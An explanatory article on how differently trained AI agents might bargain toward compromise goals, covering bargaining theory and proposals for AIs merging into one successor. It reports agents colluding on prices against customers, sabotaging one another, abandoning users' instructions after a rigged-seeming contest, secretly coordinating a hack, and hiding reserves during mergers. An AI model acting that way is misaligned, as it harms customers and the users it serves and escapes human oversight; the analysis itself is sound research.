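# Negotiated compromise goals among differently trained AI agents

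## What it means for a group of AI agents to have a goal of its own

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that plans and takes actions, such as writing and running code, placing orders or sending messages, to achieve a goal. When several agents with different goals have to act together, they may settle on a negotiated compromise goal, which none of them had at the start. Human groups often do the same. For example, a coalition government's programme rarely matches the manifesto of any party in it. Work on compromise goals among AI agents draws mostly on bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with conflicting interests share the gains from cooperating, and on philosophical work about groups that act as agents.

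This question becomes practical wherever a firm, a government or a market runs agents from more than one developer. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, puts the share of enterprises running three or more model families at 81%, up from 68%. Organisations use seven models on average, and 52% chain or orchestrate several, according to figures from the technology vendor F5 cited in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). The Pentagon launched its platform GenAI.mil with only Google's Gemini and has since announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

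None of these figures counts agents that negotiate. A clerk who drafts a letter in Gemini and checks it in Grok is using two separate tools, and in a chain, one model may only receive another's output. The question of a common goal arises once agents must decide on a joint action, such as how to split a computing budget or what to do with a database that two of them want to rewrite in different ways. In a market, the agents may also have different owners.

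### How far the agents differ

Differently trained agents run on models whose training gave them different values or goals. Copies of one model do not qualify, even if their users give them opposite instructions. To look for such differences, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Models from the same developer mostly had similar preferences. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini models favoured emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok favoured efficiency. Since the researchers designed the requests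 to expose conflicts, the counts do not measure how often the models would disagree in ordinary work.

The differences may also be fairly small by human standards. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave models from six families ten dilemmas, each in 21 wordings and with the answers in both orders. Of the 23 models that answered consistently enough to rank, nine put safety first, seven honesty and seven equity. None put helpfulness or the user's autonomy first. Together, the models filled about 2% of the four-dimensional volume that 1,649 American participants filled on the same dilemmas. Measuring by volume makes the gap look larger; along a single axis, the models spanned about 39% of the human spread. Agents from different developers would still have something to bargain over, but the sharper conflicts may well come from the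 jobs their users give them.

### Two agents and three plans

Bargaining theory describes each party's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that party prefers. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formally defines a utility function as a function from the possible states of a set of variables to the real numbers. In the paper's example, two agents have utility functions over the same variable, the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other wants as few as possible.

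Suppose agents A and B must arrange a shipment. A cares about speed and B about cost. Plan 1 sends everything by air, plan 2 sends everything by sea, and plan 3 sends the urgent goods by air and the rest by sea. If the agents cannot agree, the goods wait until a manager steps in.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: all by air | 10 | 0 |
| Plan 2: all by sea | 0 | 10 |
| Plan 3: some of each | 7 | 7 |
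| No agreement | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they reach no deal. B would rather wait for the manager than accept plan 1, and A would rather wait than accept plan 2. Both get more from plan 3 than from waiting, so they pick it, although neither ranks it first.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Waiting for the manager fails this test because plan 3 is better for both agents. All three plans pass, including the two lopsided ones, so the test doesn't determine which plan the agents should choose. The alternatives also include lotteries, such as a coin toss between plans 1 and 2. That toss has an expected value of 5 to each agent, less than the 7 each gets from plan 3, so plan 3 is still Pareto optimal. If plan 3 were worth only 4 to each, both agents would do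 better on average with the coin toss.

The disagreement point also affects who gains most. Suppose B has a private arrangement with a shipping line that is worth 8 to it if the talks fail. B now rejects plan 3, A still rejects plan 2, and no single plan is acceptable to both. Both would accept a coin toss between plans 2 and 3, which has an expected value of 8.5 for B and 3.5 for A. B gets more than before with the same preferences, only because it has less to lose if the talks fail.

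It makes sense to speak of a group's goal when a single ranking accounts for many of its choices, not just one. In the original example, the pair acts as if it ranked plan 3 first and the other two equally, an ordering that neither agent has. Bargaining theory predicts that the group's ranking will follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With equal weights, the mixed plan scores 14 and the other two score 10 each. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour.

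Neither idea requires the group to have a single mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a collective of mathematicians published from the 1930s. The collective set itself the goal of formulating modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly, and met regularly to criticise every draft. Parts of such a group can keep their own goals. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), extends the idea to AI with "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose motives may differ from those of the agents inside them.

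### A goal that no member holds

Some cases of "a goal that no member holds" are much more worrying than others. The disagreement point, meaning the outcome if there is no deal, helps separate them. Here, a member accepts an aim if it prefers that aim to no deal, and rejects it if it prefers no deal.

In the mildest case, the aim is nobody's first choice but every member accepts it, as with plan 3. A pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) produced something close to this. Three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Each seller would do best by undercutting rivals who kept their prices high, so a price floor is no seller's first choice, but all of them prefer it to a price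 war. Their customers would not. The agents were all Claude models, so their conflict came from their separate profits rather than from differences in training.

A group can also have an aim that is no member's first choice and that some members reject. If a third agent, C, joined the shipping example and the majority decided, a plan worth 7 to A, 7 to B and 1 to C would pass by two votes to one. C would vote against it because C would get 2 from no deal.

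Ordinary voting can lead a group to pursue an aim that every member rejects. Suppose three agents vote separately on whether to buy each of three machines. A wants the first and second, B the first and third, and C the second and third. All of them think that buying all three would wreck the budget, which is worse than buying nothing. Each machine gets two votes out of three, so the group buys all three.

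A group's goal can be its own even if a designer intended it. In an actor-critic system, a common design for software that learns by trial and error, the actor picks whatever action the critic scores highly, and the critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part pursues reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step version, that the system as a whole can be modelled faithfully as one agent maximising reward. The goal therefore belongs to the system rather than to either part, even though the engineers intended it. The same applies when a firm programs a coordinator to add up its agents' scores for each option and choose the one with the highest total.

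An undesigned aim has no such author. Each developer may have tested its own model in isolation, and each user may have given a sensible instruction, without anyone examining what the agents would do together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent collective agency" for new capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses, and cites work in which agents took on stable roles "that no principal assigned" (a principal is whoever an agent acts for). Some cases fall in between. The owner of the three purchasing agents, for example, chose the voting rule but not the result.

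Evidence that AI agents form such aims is recent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) cited simple termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control, but reported no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws on real events, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. The OpenAI incident involved one developer's agents, so it supports the worry about undesigned group behaviour more than it supports any prediction about bargains between differently trained agents.

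### Bargains, procedures and drift

A group can arrive at a goal through an explicit bargain, in which the agents exchange proposals and each may refuse. If every agent judges its own interests correctly and is free to walk away, none ends up worse off than it would be without a deal (its disagreement point). The bargain can therefore produce a goal that is no agent's favourite, but not one that any agent rejects.

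In each run of an Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model worked on the same piece of server software, and each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging one another. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents negotiated a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions and handed the software to the agent working in Rust.

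No user had supplied the aim "use whichever language wins the contest", and no agent had started with it. In one run, though, this new group aim favored what one agent had wanted from the beginning. The Rust agent's written reasoning shows that it proposed the contest because Rust would probably win, and that it looked for measures that would seem fair to the others.

A decision procedure works differently, because its result binds members who dislike it. The agents might vote, hold an auction or defer to a coordinator, so the group can end up with aims that some or all of its members reject. The choice of procedure also affects whether the group behaves as though it had a stable goal. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated countries whose citizens vote on pollution levels. They found that a country could be predicted as a single agent with preferences of its own if it used median voting, but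 not if it let a randomly chosen citizen decide.

A group of agents can drift into a common pattern without proposals or votes, as its members adjust to one another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they do not. Each agent remembers only its own recent encounters, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole population. Almost every population still converged on one word, sometimes the one its members had initially leaned against. For example, single agents running on Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay".

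This falls short of a group pursuing what all its members reject. A preference between two words is minor, and a match on either word earned the same points, so every agent did better with the disfavoured word than with no match. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and Quadir reports in a university account of the study that the researchers see mixed populations as a next step. But drift can occur where more is at stake than a word. When Anthropic removed all direct communication from its pricing game, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

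People disagree about what more capable agents with different goals would do. The agents might merge into one agent that serves all their values, a deal that the writer Scott Alexander named a values handshake. They might divide the available resources and each keep its own goals, or stay rivals who never stop bargaining. A fourth view is that most group aims will arise without any bargain. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems have goals definite enough to combine, whether they could reach a deal and check that the others were keeping it, and whether its terms would last.

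## Why bargaining theory predicts a weighted sum of goals

In the shipping example, adding the two agents' utilities with equal weights picked out the mixed plan. The main argument for expecting a weighted sum in other cases comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), in which the economist John Harsanyi asked how a society should weigh the welfare of its members. The mathematics works for any members with consistent preferences, and *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) restates it for a collective of rational agents.

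### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Each member maximises expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.
2. The group does the same, with a utility function of its own.
3. The members and the group all use the same probabilities.
4. If every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

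Given these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with a positive weight for each member. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights are also the same in every situation. Harsanyi left the assumption of shared probabilities implicit, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that the theorem fails without it, when the parties have different beliefs.

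*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. To adapt it to AI agents, suppose A and B each have a job waiting on a shared computer cluster, and each job can run in full, in part or not at all. Each agent's utility is 1 for a full run of its own job and 0 for no run. A values a partial run at 0.6, which means A is indifferent between a certain partial run and a 60% chance of a full one. B values its own partial run at 0.3. The group's utility is 0 if neither job runs and 1 if both run in full.

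Comparing two coin tosses gives the group's utility when both jobs run in part. In the first toss, both jobs run in part on heads and neither runs on tails. In the second, only A's job runs in part on heads and only B's does on tails. Each agent's job has a 50% chance of running in part under either toss, so each agent is indifferent between them. By the Pareto condition, the group must be indifferent too. Since the group's utility is 0 when neither job runs, its utility for both partial runs must equal its utility for A's partial run alone plus its utility for B's alone.

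A is also indifferent between its partial run and a 60% chance of a full run, and B gets nothing in either case, so the group must again be indifferent. If the group's utility for a full run of A's job alone is p, its utility for a partial run of A's job is 0.6p. By the same reasoning, B's partial run contributes 0.3q, where q is the group's utility for a full run of B's job alone. The total is 0.6p + 0.3q, the sum of the members' own utilities weighted by p and q.

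This proof assumes that any result for A can occur alongside any result for B, but a single plan often determines both results, as in the shipping example. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without this assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit.

### A geometric version

*A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates a related result by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. The result assumes only that each member of the group has a utility function and that the available outcomes form a convex set (one without dents or holes). It doesn't assume that the group itself has a utility function.

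Each outcome that A and B could bring about is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line between their points. If the agents can use any lottery, the set of achievable points contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex.

Once each agent has a weight, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a downward-sloping line, and lines further out have higher sums. Sliding the line outwards until it is about to leave the set finds the outcome with the highest sum. Armstrong's result starts instead from any Pareto optimal point and shows that some line touches the set there without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of non-negative weights for which the point has the highest sum.

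In the shipping example, the mixed plan is at a corner of the set, with a utility of 7 for each agent. Many lines can touch the set at a corner without cutting through it, so the mixed plan has the highest weighted sum for any weight for A between 30% and 70%. Where the edge of the set curves smoothly, each point on the edge has only one pair of weights.

Neither version determines what the weights should be. Harsanyi showed that a group's welfare must be a weighted sum but did not identify the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) observe in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. A 90-10 weighting satisfies the theorem as well as an equal one does. So predicting that agents will settle on a weighted sum of their goals rules out waste but does not specify how much each agent gets.

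### How Nash's rule sets the weights

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one deal among the many Pareto optimal ones. For each possible deal, take each agent's gain over its disagreement point and multiply the gains together. Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

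- The result is Pareto optimal.
- Agents in identical positions get identical results.
- Rescaling an agent's utilities makes no difference.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen makes no difference either.

Agents may also reach this deal without knowing the rule. If they take turns making offers, theory predicts that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient.

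At the deal with the largest product of gains, no small change can raise that product, so raising A's gain by 1% must lower B's by about 1%. Each agent's weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by its gain.

For example, suppose that A and B divide one unit of computing time, so that A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. Each agent's utility is the square root of its share, so a quarter of the time is worth 0.5 and all of it is worth 1. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is √x × √(1 − x). This product is largest at an even split, where each agent gains about 0.71 and the weights are equal.

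Now suppose A could secure a quarter of the time without a deal, while B would still get nothing. The disagreement point is (0.5, 0), and the product becomes (√x − 0.5) × √(1 − x). It peaks when A gets about 71% of the time. A's utility is then 0.843, a gain of 0.343, and B's utility is 0.538, a gain of the same amount because B started from zero. Dividing 1 by each gain gives 2.91 for A and 1.86 for B, so A's weight is 2.91 out of 4.77, or about 61%. An AI told to maximise 0.61√x + 0.39√(1 − x) would choose the same split.

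Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival rule in 1975 that gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the last example, A could gain at most 0.5, and B could gain at most 0.87, which it would get if A received only the quarter it could secure anyway. The rule gives each agent about 65% of its maximum gain.

| Utilities without a deal (A, B) | Rule | A's share of the time | A's weight |
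|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5, 0 | Nash | 71% | 61% |
| 0.5, 0 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 68% | 59% |

The two rules can differ more when an agent's best options disappear. If both agents again get nothing without a deal, but B's software can use at most half the computing time, Nash's rule still gives an even split, since that split remains possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises A's share to two-thirds, because B's highest possible gain has fallen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention an argument that such lost options should count because the most a party could get may shape what it aspires to.

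Either rule leaves both agents at least as well off as they would be without a deal. Maximizing a plain sum of utilities may leave an agent worse off, which is why, according to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, theorists don't usually count it as a bargaining solution. In the shipping example, B had a private arrangement worth 8 to it without a deal. Maximizing the equally weighted sum would still select the mixed plan, which is worth only 7 to B, so B would reject it.

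### Why a 60-40 mix can give one agent everything

A merged AI that maximizes a 60-40 weighted sum of two goals often won't split its resources 60-40 between them. Suppose that A and B value computing time linearly, so that each extra hour is worth as much as the last. If A gets a share x of the time, A's utility is x, B's is 1 − x, and the weighted sum is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x. This sum is highest when x = 1, so the merged AI gives all the time to A.

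Weights of 50.1% and 49.9% would have the same result. A split maximizes the sum only if the weights are exactly equal, and then every split does, because the sum is 0.5 whatever A's share is.

The agents could easily negotiate a deal that the weights alone don't preserve. If A can secure a fifth of the time without a deal and B can secure none, Nash's rule gives A 60% and B 40%. Each agent then gains 0.4 over having no deal, so their weights are equal. A joint successor given only those weights would have no reason to prefer the negotiated split to giving B everything.

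Diminishing returns solve the problem, but the shares may still differ from the weights. With square-root utilities, a 60-40 weighting allots 69% of the time to A. The shares equal the weights if the utilities are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of an agent's share is worth the same to it.

With linear utilities, the agents have to add something to the sum. They could write the split into the deal or add a tie-breaker, as Armstrong did in his proposal for merged utility functions. Not every tie-breaker would work, because using A's utility would again give A everything.

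A lottery works as well as a fixed split, because a 60% chance of all the computing time has the same expected utility for A as a certain 60% share, and B's 40% chance is as good as a 40% share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar choice in which the bargaining parties are moral theories, and a donor is torn between one that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. If both theories have linear utilities, Nash's rule supports splitting the donation, but it ranks a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their giving would be just as happy to toss the coin. This may mean that those people's values aren't linear.

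The shipping example also needs a lottery when B has its private arrangement. Nash's rule gives a 48% chance of the mixed plan and a 52% chance of sending everything by sea, with weights of 30% for A and 70% for B. Both plans score exactly 7 at those weights, so the weighted sum narrows the choice to these two plans, but the odds have to come from the bargain.

Some agents would prefer a lottery to any split. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. To this agent, a brain made from half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it, so it would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

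The argument so far covers a single resource that both agents want. When agents bargain over several issues, even those with linear utilities can agree on a real mix of their goals, because each can concede what matters least to it. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning total control, each expects 50 points out of 100. But the welfarists could agree to remove mostly the insects and other animals that the ecologists care least about, and each side might then get 60 points for certain.

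The outcome therefore depends on which decisions the talks cover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person torn between two moral theories who faces two decisions. Under one theory, the stakes of the first decision are 19 times those of the second, and under the other theory the ratio is reversed. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Nash's rule settles each by a coin toss, and each theory's expected utility is 0. If they bargain over both together, each theory gets its way on the decision where its stakes are higher, for a utility of 9 out of a possible 10. Agents that settle every dispute as it comes up could miss most of what a broader deal would offer.

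### Utilities have no common scale

A weight of 61% has meaning only once the agents have fixed the scale of their utilities. Theorists work out an agent's utilities from its choices between lotteries. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. For that person, the utility of a strawberry is exactly halfway between the other two. But the numbers at the ends of the scale are arbitrary, since bananas and coconuts could be 1 and 0, or 500 and 100, without changing the person's choices. Theorists also can't tell from people's choices whether one person's step from 0 to 1 is larger than another's.

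Multiplying all of A's utilities in the shipping example by ten would not change A's choices, but the equal-weight sum would then favour sending everything by air, which would score 100, against 77 for the mixed plan. A's weight relative to B's would have to fall by a factor of ten to restore the old ranking.

Nash's rule avoids this problem. Multiplying A's utilities by ten multiplies every product of gains by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product. The weights adjust to the new scale. In the square-root example, A's weight of 61% applies to utilities that run from 0 for no computing time to 1 for all of it.

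Peitler and Schlag instead put utilities on a common scale, setting each individual's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then add them with equal weights. They derive this method from Harsanyi's assumptions together with conditions on fairness and on what information may count. The method has two versions, depending on whether "worst" and "best" refer to the options actually available or to every option that could arise in that setting.

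The range of outcomes the scale covers can change which plan wins. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from Pearce in which four children out of five would get 1,001 toys under plan X and 1,000 under plan Y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only plan Y would cure. If the scale covers just these two plans, each child's preference counts as a full point, and X wins by four to one. If it also covers outcomes in which one of the other four dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing, and Y wins.

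However, a wider scale can give influence to options that nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker torn between a moral theory that counts only humans and one that counts all animals. With their numbers and a 0-to-1 scale, the winner among three serious proposals is a project to eradicate a disease that affects both humans and animals. If a fourth proposal is added, to inject rats with one random chemical after another, the winner becomes cash transfers to poor people, even though neither theory prefers the new proposal to any of the other three. This happens because the new proposal stretches the all-animals theory's scale so far that the differences between the serious proposals shrink on that scale.

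A common scale also ignores what each party could get on its own. In the square-root example, equal weights always lead to an even split, which is worth 0.71 to each agent. An agent that could secure 64% of the computing time without a deal would refuse, because that share is worth 0.8 to it. The disagreement point is therefore more useful than any neutral scale for predicting what self-interested agents will agree to. But bargaining rules need honest information about the agents' utilities, and *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* describes the gains from lying about them as a severe problem for both rules.

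### Whether a group must obey the independence axiom

Harsanyi assumed that the group itself maximises expected utility, which means its preferences must satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers option L to option M must still prefer L when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other axioms of expected utility theory as relatively uncontroversial and argues that independence provides most of the theory's structure.

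In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that a fair group might reasonably violate independence. Suppose a cluster has one slot left, and the group finds it equally good for A or B to have it. Many people would say that tossing a coin is better than handing the slot to A, since the toss gives both a chance. Independence rules out that preference. If the slot is worth 1 to whoever gets it, an equal-weight sum is 1 whether the group gives it to A, gives it to B or tosses a coin.

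Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of rational agents, has developed an alternative that favours the toss by multiplying the members' expected utilities instead of adding them. *Unpacking geometric rationality* reconstructs this alternative step by step. Giving the slot to either agent scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a disagreement point of zero, this is Nash's rule, so Nash's rule breaks independence too, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show. Peitler and Schlag make the broader point that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can be the favourite outcome of a group that always obeys the axioms. Harsanyi's ideal group therefore could not adopt the usual methods for finding the weights as its own preferences.

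One reply is that if the group prefers a toss to giving A the slot, it should still prefer one after the coin lands in A's favour, so it should toss again, and so on forever. If each toss carries a small loss, the losses add up while the slot stays empty. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom with arguments about sequences of choices like this one. The group can avoid the endless tossing by resolving to honour the first result, but then its preferences depend on the past as well as on future outcomes.

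Diamond's intuition can also be accepted without giving up the axiom, because "A got the slot after a fair toss" and "A got the slot by decree" can count as different outcomes with different utilities. If the agents care about fair procedures, their own utility functions will already reflect that, and if none of them does, there is no obvious reason for a bargain between them to give fair procedures any weight.

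*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on what values an AI should have, gives a similar answer to proposals for a separate equality term. It argues that intuitions about distributing goods are a poor guide to distributing utility. An agent's utility function already accounts for diminishing returns from goods, so a bonus for equality may count the same concern twice.

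The geometric version is a stronger defence of the weighted sum, and in my view the strongest, because it doesn't assume that the group obeys independence. Even the coin toss for the slot ties with the two certain outcomes for the highest equal-weight sum. But the geometric version covers only one set of options at a time. In the discussion under *A fungibility theorem*, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that a group using Nash's rule may need different weights for each new set of options, in which case no single weighted sum will reproduce all its choices. Another commenter gave the example of two people who pool their money for a lottery with animals as prizes. One of them barely cares about the prizes and can hold out for better terms, until a ticket appears that might win an ibis, which that person desperately wants.

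The post's defenders replied that the agents could bargain just once, over a policy that covers every set of options they might face. If they agree on how likely each set is, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a single weighted sum of their goals, with fixed weights. Wei Dai answered that the agents would already have done most of the choosing by the time they knew those weights, so they might as well build an AI that applies the bargaining rule directly.

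## The view that capable AIs would merge into one agent

Wei Dai first suggested building a new AI to carry out a bargain in July 2008, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

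Two AIs could also choose between trading and merging, but Dai argued that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies. They would create a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. The new AI would have no private interests, so it would avoid the lasting agency costs of a merged company. The original AIs would have to check it only once, while building it, whereas trading partners must keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements. Dai also expected this check to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

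If every pair of AIs can gain this way, the mergers might continue until one AI remains. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, whose goal would be a weighted average of all the original goals. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future with one dominant AI with a fairly stable balance among many AIs that both compete and cooperate. By Dai's argument, that balance could end through voluntary mergers, without any AI defeating the others.

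AIs that cannot merge might get the same result if each rewrites itself to maximise the shared utility function. They would need to check that the others had done so, and Dai suggested using a trusted third party for this. But once only two blocs remain, no third party is left, so the process might stop just short of a singleton.

### Building the successor together

Tim Freeman, another contributor to SL4, proposed a way for one AI to prove to another, without a third party, what code it runs. AI A agrees to have its replacement built from scratch while AI B watches. Once both have seen that the new machine runs the agreed code, A shuts down and gives the machine all its resources. Dai noticed that the two AIs would merge if B also shut down and gave its resources to the same machine.

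A later version of the procedure has four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of the successor.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both parents shut down, and the successor pursues their combined goals.

The most obvious opportunity to cheat comes at the third step, when B could keep its resources after A has handed over its own. Dai's solution was to program the successor to do exactly what A would have done if B fails to transfer, and what B would have done if A fails to transfer. The successor carries out the joint plan only if both transfer, so neither parent loses anything by going first. Transferring resources in small instalments would limit the damage if something still went wrong. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise describes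 two superintelligences that supervise the construction of a third and give it power in small instalments.

One sceptic with business experience replied that almost every deal involves some cheating, in a new form each time. For instance, if both parents are supposed to shut down at the same moment, one might stay on. It would have little to gain from this if it had handed over everything, but it might benefit if it had hidden reserves. Defenders of the procedure answered that AIs could devise a more secure process than humans can. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future AIs' abilities and doesn't explain how they would find the reserves. Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes the necessary technology.

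### What a merger can enforce

Readers of Dai's proposal turned it into a game, which makes it possible to see exactly what a merger would achieve. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple test case. Two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or inform on the other, and *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives these sentences:

| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 2 years, B: 2 years | A: 4 years, B: 1 year |
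| A informs | A: 1 year, B: 4 years | A: 3 years, B: 3 years |

Informing saves each prisoner a year whatever the other does. If both inform for that reason, each serves three years, although they could have served two.

In the merger version, each player submits a plan for both of them and a fallback move of its own. If the two plans match, a joint machine carries out the shared plan. If they differ, each player makes its fallback move. Suppose both submit the plan "we both stay silent" and the fallback "inform". If one player switches to a different plan, the other informs, and the player who switched serves at least three years instead of two. Neither therefore has a reason to change its plan.

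The same reasoning applies to any plan that gives each player at least its security level, which is the best result it can guarantee for itself whatever the other does (here, a three-year sentence). A would do better to refuse a plan in which it always serves four years and B serves one. But a coin toss to decide who informs on whom would meet this condition, with an average sentence of two and a half years each, even though both players would prefer mutual silence. A plan for both to inform would also meet it.

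A merger can therefore enforce a mediocre deal as well as a good one, and the parties still have to choose which deal to make. Dai accepted this and said that the aim was to eliminate courts, not bargaining. For two players, the stable outcomes are the same as under a merger if each instead submits a program that can read the other's. Merging is therefore only one way to enforce a deal, and the argument for preferring it depends on how reliable it would be and how few resources it would take.

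### Mergers that the parents would refuse

Less than two months after the first post, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described two cases in which sensible AIs would refuse to create a successor that maximises a weighted average.

In the first case, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, either through a destructive war or by dividing the universe equally. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

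As in the case where a 60-40 weighting gives one agent everything, a lottery helps here. Both AIs might accept a merger that gave each close to a 50% chance of success. Dai pointed out that a successor following standard decision theory could not prefer a coin toss to both certain outcomes. But the two AIs could toss the coin themselves and then build an ordinary utility maximiser with the winning goal.

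In the second case, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each will make an attempt, because it values the attempt at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor with the average of their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would value an attempt at only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

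At least one parent must be overconfident, since two different combinations can't each have a 90% chance of being right. The successor's caution may therefore be wiser than either parent's plan. But each parent decides whether to merge using its own beliefs, which imply that the merger would waste a good opportunity. The parents could solve this particular problem by requiring the successor to try both combinations.

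Dai concluded more broadly that standard decision theory suits individuals better than AIs that represent a group's interests. Dai later turned from averages to cooperative game theory, which assumes the parties can enforce their agreements, because its solutions give each parent enough reason to merge.

### The values handshake

Scott Alexander described the values handshake in a 2018 blog post about cooperation between possible universes. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* points out that he published it on April Fool's Day, which let him deny having meant it seriously.

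In the post, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has good reasons to avoid a war. It might lose everything, and even a victory could leave it too weak to resist a third party. Both would have to spend resources on weapons, and the losing side might try to destroy the universe. If both AIs can predict who would win, they can avoid fighting by agreeing on terms that reflect the likely result. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, both might rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

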